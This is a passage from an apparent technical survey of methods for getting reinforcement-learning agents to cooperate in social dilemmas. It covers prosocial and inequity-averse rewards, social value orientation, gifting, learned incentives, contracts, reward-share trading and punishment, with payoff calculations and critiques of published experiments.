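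In their matrix experiments, mutual cooperation gave each agent 2, defecting always gave 1, and the researchers varied the loss from cooperating alone. Having one agent with w = 0.5 helped almost as much as having two, but neither arrangement guaranteed cooperation, because w = 0.5 only halves how often a partner must cooperate for cooperating to break even. If a lone cooperator gets −2, this break-even frequency falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

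With five agents, the effect of prosocial agents depended on who interacted with whom. Making one agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that the whole group cooperated when that agent was central and the other four played only with it, but had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a "weak-link" game, where the lowest effort in the group determines the benefit for all, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly. Raising one agent's effort above the group's minimum helps nobody, so a weight on others' rewards gives the agent no incentive to do it.

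In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prosocial reward changes the agent's behaviour but not its partner's. Cooperating costs the agent 1 and gives its partner 3, so the agent cooperates whatever the partner does if 3w > 1 − w, or w > 1/4. This is equivalent to the reward-exchange threshold of s* = 3/4, which is 1 − w at w = 1/4. But a selfish partner still gains 1 by defecting. Further training doesn't correct this, because at w = 0.5 the exploited agent receives a training reward of 2, compared with 1 for mutual defection. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this exploitation.

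### Who would install such a preference?

An owner interested only in its own agent's reward seems to have no reason to make that agent care about other agents' rewards. The table shows what the agents actually receive if each owner can either choose w = 0.5 or leave its agent selfish.

| Owners who install the preference | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| Only owner 1 | 0, 4 | 4, 4 |
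| Neither | 1, 1 | 4, 4 or 1, 1 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma column repeats the game's payoff table, so the preference has only moved the dilemma from the agents to their owners. In the Stag Hunt, even a selfish owner can gain by giving its agent the preference, provided that the partner keeps learning. Peysakhovich and Lerer concede that a selfish agent does better against a partner that cannot adapt.

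*Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) gave each agent an extra reward, which a tiny neural network calculated from all players' recent or expected rewards. Populations of 50 agents trained by playing Clean Up and Harvest in groups of five. The agents' policies changed through reinforcement learning, while an evolutionary process copied and mutated the parameters of the reward networks.

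If evolution selects each reward network by its own agent's return, altruism should not spread when groups form at random. An agent that helps others gets a lower return than they do, so its reward network is copied less often. Wang and colleagues therefore gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total return, while still selecting policies by individual return. They report that this resolved the dilemmas without a hand-designed preference. Their other method grouped agents with similarly cooperative partners, but it requires a reliable sign of who cooperates.

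A single designer who trains every agent can judge a preference by what the whole group achieves, as in group-level selection, and no rival owner gains by removing the preference.

Such a designer could also reward every agent with the group's total. Hughes and colleagues object that credit assignment gets harder as the group grows, that the total may be unavailable for reasons such as privacy, and that agents trained on it adapt too closely to their particular partners. The privacy argument is weak, since their own agents observe a running average of everyone's rewards.

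### Guilt and envy

Inequity aversion penalises differences between an agent's reward and the rewards of others. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain people's behaviour in experiments:

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The α term applies when the agent is behind another agent, and the β term when it is ahead. The researchers use "envy" and "guilt" as shorthand for the two penalties.

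If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma have β = 0.5 and α = 0, defecting on a cooperator is worth 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. The other payoffs don't change, so an agent does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. Any β above 1/4 turns the game into a Stag Hunt like this. This protects the agent better than a prosocial reward does, because the agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner that always defects. The drawback is that mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

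In a Markov game, agents earn rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would be misleading. Each agent instead has a smoothed reward,

eᵢ(t) = γλeᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t),

which carries over a fraction γλ of its previous value. This makes small weights powerful. With a carry-over of 0.975, the value Wang and colleagues used, one apple adds a total of 40 to the smoothed reward over later steps. At β = 0.05, an agent that eats an apple while the others have none would eventually lose about 2 in penalties for a gain of 1. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β = 0.05 and α = 5.

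They compared groups of five inequity-averse agents with selfish groups trained by the same algorithm, and the two penalties worked in different games:

| Penalty | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt (being ahead) | Large gain when all five have it; two agents clean consistently | Small gain when all five have it |
| Envy (being behind) | No gain | Large gain, even when only one of five has it |

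Guilt, the penalty for being ahead of others, works by changing the agent's own behavior. In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, which grows apples for the others, and it soon learns this by trial and error. In Harvest, the agent would have to leave apples unpicked, and how much that helps depends on the changing layout of the apples, so the signal is noisy.

Envious agents influence others by fining them with a beam, which reduces the target's reward by 50 in both games. In Harvest, an envious agent fines those who take too much as they do it, and the others learn restraint. In Clean Up, fining an agent for staying in the orchard doesn't make cleaning any more attractive. When the researchers delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared, which suggests that the preferences work partly by giving an immediate signal of harm that would otherwise appear much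 later.

Each penalty has a drawback. The fines in Harvest destroyed much of the reward, so the agents' total return rose much less than the number of apples they ate. In a small test with two separate rooms, envious agents pressed a button that removed their richer neighbour's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Guilty agents gave away some of their own apples.

Hughes and colleagues also describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable", since guilt solved Clean Up only when most of the group had it. This can be reconciled with the Prisoner's Dilemma calculation because Clean Up resembles Chicken in that nobody eats if nobody cleans. In Chicken, an agent with β above 1/3 cooperates with everyone, because it would incur the penalty for exploiting a cooperator and would get nothing by defecting against a defector.

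### A target for the split

Social value orientation, a concept from social psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, expressed it as an angle. If r̄ is the average reward of the other agents, the current split is

θ = arctan(r̄/rᵢ),

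and the agent's training reward is

uᵢ = rᵢ − k|θ* − θ|,

where θ* is the agent's target and k sets how much missing it matters. A target of 0° favours the agent alone, 45° an equal split, and 90° a split in which everything goes to the others. The angle depends only on proportions. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma both give 45°, so only the agent's own reward favours cooperation.

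The researchers trained populations of 30 agents that played five at a time. In uniform populations all agents had the same target, and in varied ones the targets were spread around an average. The games were Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest with clearly separate apple patches. The table gives average total return and equality.

| Population | HarvestPatch: total | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: total | Clean Up: equality |
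|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Varied, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Populations of pure altruists had high totals but very unequal returns. If every agent tries to let the others have the apples, somebody still has to eat them. Most agents ended up serving the group while a few specialised in collecting. (The Clean Up equality scores near a total of zero mean little, because the formula divides by the total.)

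McKee and colleagues conclude that variety within a population helps. They compared the median agent's return, which a few very successful agents cannot raise. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in varied populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Clean Up, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2. These medians are evidently on a different scale from the totals.

But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety, and a moderately altruistic target may matter more than the mixture. The uniform populations had targets of 0°, 45° or 90°, so none matched the 75° average of the successful varied populations. At 45°, the only average the two groups share, variety made little difference to the totals. Among the varied populations, a wider spread of targets went with a higher median in HarvestPatch when the average target was high, but the corresponding effect in Clean Up was not statistically significant.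 The researchers had also chosen k by testing all-altruist populations, which may have put the 45° agents at a disadvantage.

The targets shaped how agents behaved. In one successful population with varied targets from each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more of the river, started cleaning while apples remained, and more often left the last apple in a patch uneaten.

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the angle differently, to set the weights in a sum:

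uᵢ = rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ.

With two agents, this is a prosocial reward on a different scale. A negative angle makes the partner's losses rewarding. The researchers trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° on versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents walk around collecting resources before they interact. They then stopped training these four and trained a selfish newcomer to play with them, to see whether meeting varied partners would teach it to adapt.

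In the Stag Hunt, the newcomer trained with varied partners learned to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. It scored 0.876 against unfamiliar partners on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.856 for a newcomer trained with selfish partners. In Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, it scored lower than the newcomer trained with selfish partners (0.696 against 0.745, and 0.738 against 0.777).

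The weights explain the failure in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With the payoffs used there, cooperating is dominant for any angle above about 34°, and defecting is dominant at 0° and below. Each of the four partners therefore either always cooperated or always defected, and defecting is the best reply to both. Reciprocity can develop only if some partners respond to what the learner does.

### Preferences that change and stay partly hidden

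Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, found a way to produce such partners. At the start of each training episode, the program divides the agents into random groups, some with only one member. Within a group, it draws random weights for how much each agent's training reward depends on each member's reward, and scales them to add up to 1. Each agent sees these weights with some random error and knows how large its error tends to be. So one agent may know it has an ally while the other is unsure and has to judge from behaviour.

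Baker tested the trained agents in the original game, without social preferences or errors. This partly answers a selfish owner's objection, because the trained agent pursues only its own reward. It cooperates because it has learned a strategy for dealing with partners that may be friendly or hostile. Baker cites a precedent from economics, a 1982 proof by Kreps and colleagues that players in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round will often cooperate if each thinks the other might prefer cooperation.

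The first test was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, and 4 and −2 when one defects. Selfish learners ended up always defecting. Agents trained with Baker's method cooperated with one another and defected more against a partner that always defected than against one that always cooperated. The results, averaged over ten training runs, depended on the agents knowing different things:

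| What two agents saw during training | What they learned |
|---|---|
| Different errors, of different typical sizes | To cooperate with each other and retaliate against defectors |
| Different errors, of the same typical size | To cooperate, but with weaker retaliation |
| Identical errors | To defect always |

Reciprocity also never emerged when teammates shared rewards equally and saw their relationships without error. Another important factor was that each agent had a 10% chance of using an older version of its policy, which gave its partners more varied behaviour to respond to.

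With three agents, two played in each round while the third watched. An agent that had only watched a newcomer usually cooperated with it if the newcomer had cooperated with others, and defected if it had not. Selfish learners never learned to do this. In a harder test, an agent first played with a cooperative partner and later had to tell it apart from a constant defector. The agent cooperated more often with its former partner than with the defector, by up to 60% in some runs, but far from reliably.

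The method also produced teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents picks another or sits out. Two agents that pick each other get 2 each. If an agent's choice is not returned, it loses 2 and the agent it picked gets 1. Selfish learners formed no pairs and earned nothing. Agents trained with random preferences formed pairs that usually lasted through the episode.

In Oasis, a simulated physical world with enough food for only two of three agents, these agents lived longer on average than selfish learners. At the highest level of uncertainty, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which suggests that the other two had teamed up against it. Agents trained this way still did worse than agents trained in a fixed team of two, so they fell short of what was possible in the game. Training was also slow, with 1,000 iterations taking about 3.8 million episodes.

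Hidden information isn't always necessary. In Clean Up and Harvest, random preferences produced high total returns whether agents saw them accurately or with error. A later section covers whether agents with learned reciprocity hold up against partners trained to exploit them.

### Fairness as the objective

A recent approach builds fairness into what agents maximise. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use proportional fairness, which adds up the logarithms of the agents' expected returns. Agent i maximises

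log Vᵢ + c Σⱼ≠ᵢ log Vⱼ,

where Vᵢ is agent i's own expected discounted return and c is the weight on others. The logarithm makes a gain count for more when the agent that receives it has little. Going from 1 to 2 counts as much as going from 10 to 20.

In a two-agent dilemma where defecting is tempting, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when

c ≥ log(T/R) / log(R/S).

Here R is the reward for mutual cooperation, T the reward for defecting on a cooperator, and S what that cooperator gets. All rewards must be above zero, so the formula doesn't apply to the running Prisoner's Dilemma as it stands. The threshold is 0.16 if every payoff is 1 higher and 0.28 if every payoff is 10 higher, so it depends on where the reward scale starts. Multiplying one agent's rewards by a constant doesn't change the threshold, because this only adds a constant to their logarithms. The same multiplication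 can change total welfare and the self-interest level s*.

Passing the threshold doesn't make cooperation dominant. When every payoff is 1 higher, an agent needs a weight of at least 0.76 to cooperate with a defector. Between 0.16 and 0.76, the game is again a Stag Hunt.

Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up, each with its own network. With the weight c set to 1, groups trained for proportional fairness ate about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, while groups trained on the sum of all rewards levelled off near 40. In those lower-scoring groups, only two agents harvested and equality was about 0.2. Among the weights compared, c = 0.7 did best and c = 1 did worst, although inequality was low at every weight.

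Collecting 120 apples would also have scored higher than collecting 40 under the summed objective, but the agents trained on it failed to learn how. The higher total therefore doesn't show that fairness is a better goal for maximising total reward. The fair objective may be easier to learn because it divides each agent's part of the learning signal by that agent's expected return, which reduces the influence of agents that are already doing well. Training was also short, at 300,000 steps in episodes of 100, compared with 18 million steps for each stage of Willis and colleagues' reward-exchange experiments. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that apples were plentiful for seven agents, so the test provides little evidence about scarcity, and that they have no proof that learning converges.

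Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to use human data to set the strength of an agent's preference. Two agents took turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery that affected both. The chooser received a penalty when a lottery left its partner with less than the expected amount. The researchers estimated the weight of this penalty, 1.118, from changes in the reported happiness of 40 people doing a similar task.

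| Guilt weight | Safe choices | Reported welfare | Average penalty | Difference between agents' returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 22.7 | 0 | 2.55 |
| 0.5 | 15% | 20.4 | 2.1 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 40% | 20.1 | 3.1 | 1.78 |
| 1.118 | 46% | 18.4 | 2.9 | 1.55 |

The people chose the safe option 48% of the time, so the estimated weight matched them best. Reported welfare falls as equality rises, probably because the figure includes the penalty, which doesn't reduce what anyone receives. The agents in the first two rows behaved almost alike, yet their reported welfare differs by nearly the same amount as the penalty. Adding the penalty back gives 22.7, 22.5, 23.2 and 21.3, with no steady decline. The human estimate is also too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.44), and each row comes from a single training run.

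### Which outcome should the preference favour?

Choosing a social preference means choosing which outcomes count as better, and common measures disagree. Suppose two agents can settle into any of four arrangements:

| Rewards | Total | Product | Lowest reward | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 2 | **13** | 22 | 2 | 0.65 |
| 8, 4 | 12 | **32** | 4 | 0.83 |
| 6, 5 | 11 | 30 | **5** | 0.95 |
| 3, 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 | **1** |

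Agents with a prosocial weight of 0.5 favour the highest total. Proportional fairness with c = 1 favours the highest product, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying rewards. A designer concerned with the worst-off agent would choose 6 and 5, and one concerned only with equality would choose 3 and 3, which leaves both agents worse off. With the envy weight of 5 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the agent that gets 5 while its partner gets 6 would also prefer 3 each, because the unequal outcome is worth only 5 − 5 = 0 to it.

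In Prisoner's Buddy, the five agents can earn at most 8 in total per round, by forming two pairs. The agent left over gets nothing, and if the pairs stay together, it is the same agent every round. If the pairs changed from round to round, the total would stay the same and every agent could earn something.

Designers face a similar choice in McKee and colleagues' results for HarvestPatch, but not for Clean Up. In Clean Up, the varied population with an average target of 75° had both the highest total and the highest equality. In HarvestPatch, uniform altruists had the highest total, averaging 311 per player, while the uniform 45° population was the most equal but averaged 133. The varied 75° population averaged 234 but was less equal than the 45° one, so its worst-off agents could have received more or less than 133.

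## Can agents pay or punish one another into cooperating?

Reward exchanges and social preferences depend on what agents receive, but incentives can also depend on what an agent does, as with a payment for cleaning the river or a fine for eating the last apple in a patch. In this report's Prisoner's Dilemma example, an agent gets exactly 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever its partner does. A payment of more than 1 for cooperating makes cooperation dominant, and so does a fine of more than 1 for defecting. The difficulty is finding someone with a reason to make the payment or to give up reward to impose the fine.

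### Gifts

The simplest design adds one action, giving reward away, and leaves the agents to learn when to use it. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with ten agents in a version of Commons Harvest. Each agent had a beam that removed others from the game for 25 steps and a second beam that split a gift of 1 among everyone in range. The researchers compared three rules for funding the gifts:

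- Zero-sum: the giver loses what the recipients gain.
- Fixed budget: each agent has 40 to give away per episode and cannot keep any of it.
- Replenishable budget: an agent gets 1 to give away for every two apples it collects.

Without gifts, the agents overharvested from roughly episode 1,500 to 3,500 of training before their returns recovered. Neither kind of gift budget changed this. With zero-sum gifts, returns dipped only briefly and reached their final level nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

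Generosity explains little of this. Early in training the agents often act at random, so they sometimes give by accident, and under the zero-sum rule an accidental gift reduces the giver's reward. Lupu and Precup believe that agents learned to remove others from in front of them partly to avoid this loss. These agents were already accurate with the removal beam when apples became scarce, and every group eventually protected the apples by keeping some of its members out of the game. When the researchers disabled both beams, agents from every group ended up overharvesting, although those trained with zero-sum gifts took longer to do so.

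Under all three rules, agents almost stopped giving by the end of training. A gift leaves the giver worse off at first and can benefit it only if recipients respond later. These agents could not tell one another apart, so they could not return a favour or exclude agents that took gifts and gave nothing.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (Wang, Beliaev and colleagues, 2021) proves that in a game played once, giving is always worse than taking the same action without the gift. Adding gifts therefore doesn't change the equilibria in which agents don't randomise, and nobody gives in any of them. The paper proposes allowing zero-sum gifts temporarily during training to help agents reach the better equilibrium of a Stag Hunt. In its version of the game, agents who hunt together earn 2 each, an agent who forages earns 1, and an agent who hunts alone loses 2, 6 or 10.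 The table shows how many of 1,024 training runs ended with everyone hunting.

| Game | Without gifts | With gifts of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting alone costs 2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| Hunting alone costs 6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| Hunting alone costs 10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Four agents, hunting alone costs 6 | 5.1% | 7.4% |
| Ten rounds, hunting alone costs 6 | 0.0% | 19.7% |

Gifts help when the risk is high, but about four runs in five still fail. The researchers say that a gift reduces the recipient's risk, which encourages it to hunt. In a single round, however, both agents choose at the same time, so a gift raises the recipient's reward equally whether it hunts or forages and cannot change which action is better on average. The improvement must come from how gifts affect the course of learning, which makes it hard to predict whether other algorithms would benefit. In repeated games, an agent can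 make its gift depend on what its partner did before, which makes new equilibria possible.

### Learning what to pay

A payment for cooperating usually works only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that follow in the same episode, so it registers the cost of paying and misses the benefit. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, address this with a method called LIO. Each agent has a policy for acting and a separate incentive function, a neural network that takes in the agent's observation and the other agents' actions and sets a payment to each of them. Training repeats four steps:

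1. The agents play an episode. Each one's reward is what the environment gives it plus the payments it receives.
2. Each recipient updates its policy to collect more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to raise its own environment reward in the second episode, minus a charge for the payments it made in the first.

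The last step uses the chain rule. If η stands for the parameters of agent i's incentive function, θ̂ⱼ for recipient j's updated policy and Jᵢ for agent i's environment return in the second episode, then

∇_η Jᵢ = Σⱼ (∇_η θ̂ⱼ)ᵀ ∇_θ̂ⱼ Jᵢ.

The first factor is how a small change in the payments would have changed what the recipient learned. The second is how the resulting change in the recipient's behaviour would have affected the payer.

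Yang and colleagues designed a game called Escape Room to show the difference. In the two-agent version, one agent must pull a lever, which loses it 1 point, so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. The best total is 9. Ordinary learners never earned a positive total, because neither had a reason to pull the lever. Learners that could also choose to give reward as an action solved the game in some runs and failed in others. LIO agents came close to the best total in both this version and a three-agent version where two agents had to pull the lever.

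In a small two-agent version of Clean Up, one LIO agent became a cleaner, and the other became a harvester that picked nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. Their total reward approached that of a single learner controlling both. After about 40,000 episodes, the harvester also paid the cleaner for firing the cleaning beam and missing, probably because the cleaner by then always succeeded and gave it no recent examples of failure.

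Payments can make both agents cooperate with no net transfer between them. If each agent in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example pays its partner 1.1 for cooperating, both cooperate, the payments cancel out, and each ends up with 3. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation in their version of the game, assuming exact gradients.

The outcome is much less equal if only one agent can pay. An agent that pays 1.1 and defects gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9, while its cooperating partner gets 1.1, barely more than the 1 it would get from mutual defection. Yang and colleagues saw this happen when they paired an LIO agent with an ordinary learner, which cooperated for payment while the LIO agent defected. They leave open how to stop an agent from using incentives to exploit others. Their method also doesn't let recipients refuse a payment.

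In its basic form, LIO has access to the other agents' policy parameters and learning updates. A decentralised variant estimates their policies from their behaviour, but it still needs each agent's observations, actions and rewards, and it assumes that they learn by reinforcement. This variant solved both versions of Escape Room, but more slowly than the basic form. Competing firms would be unlikely to give each other such access, although it is easy to arrange in a simulation.

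### When the reward scale changes

If all the rewards in the game become ten times as large, the game is strategically the same, but a payment of 1.1 no longer works because defecting now gains 10. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that this makes most incentive schemes fragile, since rewards change when sensors wear out, demand shifts or designers revise specifications.

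In MATE, agents acknowledge one another's good results with tokens of a fixed value x. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this gives each agent an extra 2x for mutual cooperation, while a lone cooperator gains x and a lone defector loses x. Suppose that, without tokens, an agent whose partner cooperates earns 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Tokens worth 1 change these rewards to 5 and 3, so cooperating earns more. If the game's rewards are ten times as large and the tokens stay the same, cooperating earns 32 and defecting earns 39, so defecting earns more again.

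The remedy, called DRIVE, calculates the incentive from the agents' rewards. When a step goes at least as well as an agent expected, the agent sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward in the current round of training and sends back the difference. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and each neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest difference it calculated.

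Suppose agent 2 keeps defecting while agent 1 cooperates. Agent 2 reports 4, agent 1 has an average of 0, and the difference is −4. Agent 2 ends up with 0 and agent 1 with 4. They have swapped rewards, as they would in a reward exchange with s = 0, so cooperating is dominant. Multiplying everyone's rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to them all, does not change this.

Averaging weakens the penalty for a single defection. If agent 1 has averaged 3 from long cooperation and agent 2 defects once, the difference is only 3 − 4 = −1, so agent 2 keeps 3, as much as it would have earned by cooperating. The proof of dominance relies on the full swap, which requires repeated defection.

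Altmann and colleagues trained agents in four games, 20 times each, while changing a multiplier on all rewards. The multiplier rose steadily to five, decayed to about 2% of its starting value, went up in steps from ten, or oscillated. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE were the most cooperative methods in the Coins game, where agents harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour, and MATE was slightly ahead in a 12-agent Harvest. With changing rewards, MATE's cooperation deteriorated in almost every test, sometimes falling below that of agents with no incentives. LIO's cooperation held steady in the four-agent Coins game but got worse elsewhere. DRIVE was largely unaffected, apart from short dips when the oscillating multiplier came close to zero and left almost no reward to compare.

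The guarantee covers only changes that affect all agents alike. If one agent's rewards doubled and the other's did not, mutual cooperation would look unequal, and the scheme would penalise the agent with the larger rewards. DRIVE also relies on honest reports. Altmann and colleagues show that defectors still face a penalty as long as each has at least one neighbour that follows the protocol, but they concede that false replies could impose penalties on innocent agents. Each agent also has to apply the adjustment to its own reward, so an owner could avoid it by training an agent on the unadjusted reward.

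### Contracts

With binding agreements, agents don't need to trust one another to keep transferring reward. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds a negotiation stage before a Markov game. One agent proposes a contract specifying how much reward agents transfer to one another in given states and after given actions. The others accept or refuse. If all accept, the transfers happen automatically for the rest of the game. If any agent refuses, they play the original game.

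Take a contract under which a defector pays the other player 2:

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Without a contract | With the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Defect, defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is dominant, so both cooperate and nobody pays anything. Both also have reason to sign, since they would otherwise get 1 each. Any payment above 1 would work.

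The main theorem extends this to every fully observed Markov game. If the available contracts are varied enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare. In such an equilibrium, the agents' strategies remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onwards, including after a refusal, which rules out empty threats.

The theorem holds because the proposer does best by making the total reward as large as possible. The other agents accept a contract if they expect at least as much as they would get after a refusal, and the proposer can keep whatever is left once it has promised them that much.

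By the same reasoning, the proposer gets the entire gain, so contracts guarantee an efficient outcome but not a fair one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the proposer can add a clause requiring its partner to pay it 2 whatever happens. Both still cooperate, but the proposer gets 5 and its partner gets 1, no more than the partner would get by refusing.

Side payments of this kind can also win over an agent that would reject an equal split. In Chicken, for example, an agent that expects to get 4 by exploiting the proposer would reject an offer of 3. The proposer expects only 1 if the agent refuses, and the two can earn 6 together by cooperating, so the proposer can offer the agent 4 and keep 2.

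The theorem assumes that the agents observe the whole state, because payments can depend only on what the contract can detect. It fails when several agents can make proposals. It also describes equilibria and does not prove that learning agents will find them.

The experiments used simple contracts with one amount to negotiate. In Clean Up, when an agent removed a piece of pollution, the other agents split the payment it received. In Harvest, an agent that picked an apple in a sparse area had to pay the others. The tests included groups of two, four and eight agents. Standard algorithms learned cooperative behaviour in both single-move games and longer ones.

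Exploration is difficult because an agent cannot judge a proposed contract until it knows how everyone would behave under it. The journal version, *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani, 2024), uses a training method adapted from multi-objective learning and tests it on simulated traffic, pollution and shared resources. It also shows that a richer set of contracts raises welfare even when agents observe only part of the state, although more contracts take longer to explore.

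Writing the contract can be the larger burden. Willis and colleagues object that agents may have to specify payments for every combination of actions in every state. The designers of the experiments avoided this problem because they already knew which action mattered and left the agents to settle only the payment for it. When nobody knows in advance what cooperation consists of, there is no obvious action to attach a payment to.

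### Trading stakes in rewards

An agent that owns a share of another's future reward has a reason to help it, and the designer doesn't have to specify what counts as helping. *Learning to Participate through Trading of Reward Shares*, by Schmid and colleagues, lets agents trade these shares in a market. Unlike a fixed reward exchange, a market does not require everyone to give up the same fraction or to agree at the same time.

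In the earlier example of a one-sided promise, agent 1 holds 40% of agent 2's reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Agent 1 then cooperates, but agent 2 still defects. Not counting the price of the stake, agent 1 ends up with 1.6 and agent 2 with 2.4.

Agent 1 therefore earns more than the 1 it gets from mutual defection, as long as it pays less than 0.6 for the purchase. If agent 2 then also buys 40% of agent 1's reward, both cooperate and each earns 3 before payments.

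The example also shows why the stakes are hard to value. Under mutual defection, 40% of agent 2's reward is worth 0.4. After the trade, agent 2 earns 4, so the same stake is worth 1.6, but agent 1 has to give up its own reward of 1 to bring this about. A buyer therefore has to predict how the trade will change behaviour, including its own. Willis and colleagues cite the need for such valuations as one reason to prefer their approach, in which agents make a single agreement to donate fixed fractions of their rewards.

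A contract on actions requires evidence of who defected, while a stake in rewards requires an accurate record of what each agent earned. Stakes can also reward helpful behaviour that no designer thought to list. However, they transfer reward all the time, whereas a contract can deter defection without transferring any if everyone complies.

### Punishment

Fines have an advantage over payments for cooperating because they are rarely needed once everyone cooperates, but until then someone has to impose them. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can fine a defector 1.1 by giving up 1.1 of its own reward. A defector that exploits a cooperator then gets 2.9 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get if both cooperated. The cooperator that imposes the fine gets −1.1 instead of 0, so in a single round it would do better not to impose it. This creates a second dilemma, because everyone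 benefits from deterrence but each agent would prefer that another imposed the fines.

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, use a fixed rule to impose fines, so the agent learns only how to act in the game, not whether to punish.

To recognise defection without hand labelling, each agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt its own reward the most in a given situation. An action counts as a defection if the network gives it more than an equal share of the probability, and the fine rises with that probability. In a public goods game with partial contributions, the rule imposed the full fine for contributing nothing, 79% of it for contributing 0.1, 70% for 0.2, and none for a full contribution.

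The rule also adjusts for whether punishment works. It divides time into windows and counts a window as a failure if the other agent's defections did not decrease, unless they were low and stable. The larger the fraction of failures, the less often the agent punishes, so it loses less reward fining partners that never change.

The public goods game shows how large a fine must be. Each of five agents can contribute 1 to a pool, which triples and is then shared equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own contribution and so loses 0.4. If each of the four others fines a non-contributor δ, contributing pays when

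4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1.

In training, the agents cooperated fully at fines of 0.3 or more, for any cost to the punisher up to 1.4. At a fine of 0.2, they did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4. The formula omits this cost because the proof assumes agents pay it whether or not they contribute. An agent that could stop punishing would save that cost, so the result shows that automatic punishment can sustain cooperation but doesn't solve the dilemma of who punishes.

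Tang and colleagues also tested four longer games, with five training runs for each: Coins, a Stag Hunt, a snow-clearing game where one agent loses 4 points and everyone gains 6, and a foraging game where some agents can take valuable berries and permanently reduce the value of the others' berries. The table gives the group's total reward from the environment.

| Version | Coins | Snow clearing | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
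|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained, random detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Always punishes defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Detection therefore matters a great deal, although random punishment is a weak baseline. The adaptive probability made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It was useful against scripted agents that always defected, where the version without it kept giving up reward to impose fines that had no effect. In Foraging, the full method succeeded, while D3C, the reward-sharing method from an earlier section, did worse than independent learners. These totals leave out the reward agents lost by being fined and by imposing fines, so they overstate welfare while agents were still learning to comply.

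The detector flags harm to the punisher, which is not always harm to the group. An agent that reaches an apple first lowers its rival's reward even when apples are plentiful and no dilemma exists, and the detector could classify this as defection. Willis and colleagues note the related danger that selfish agents may punish cooperators to keep them from succeeding.

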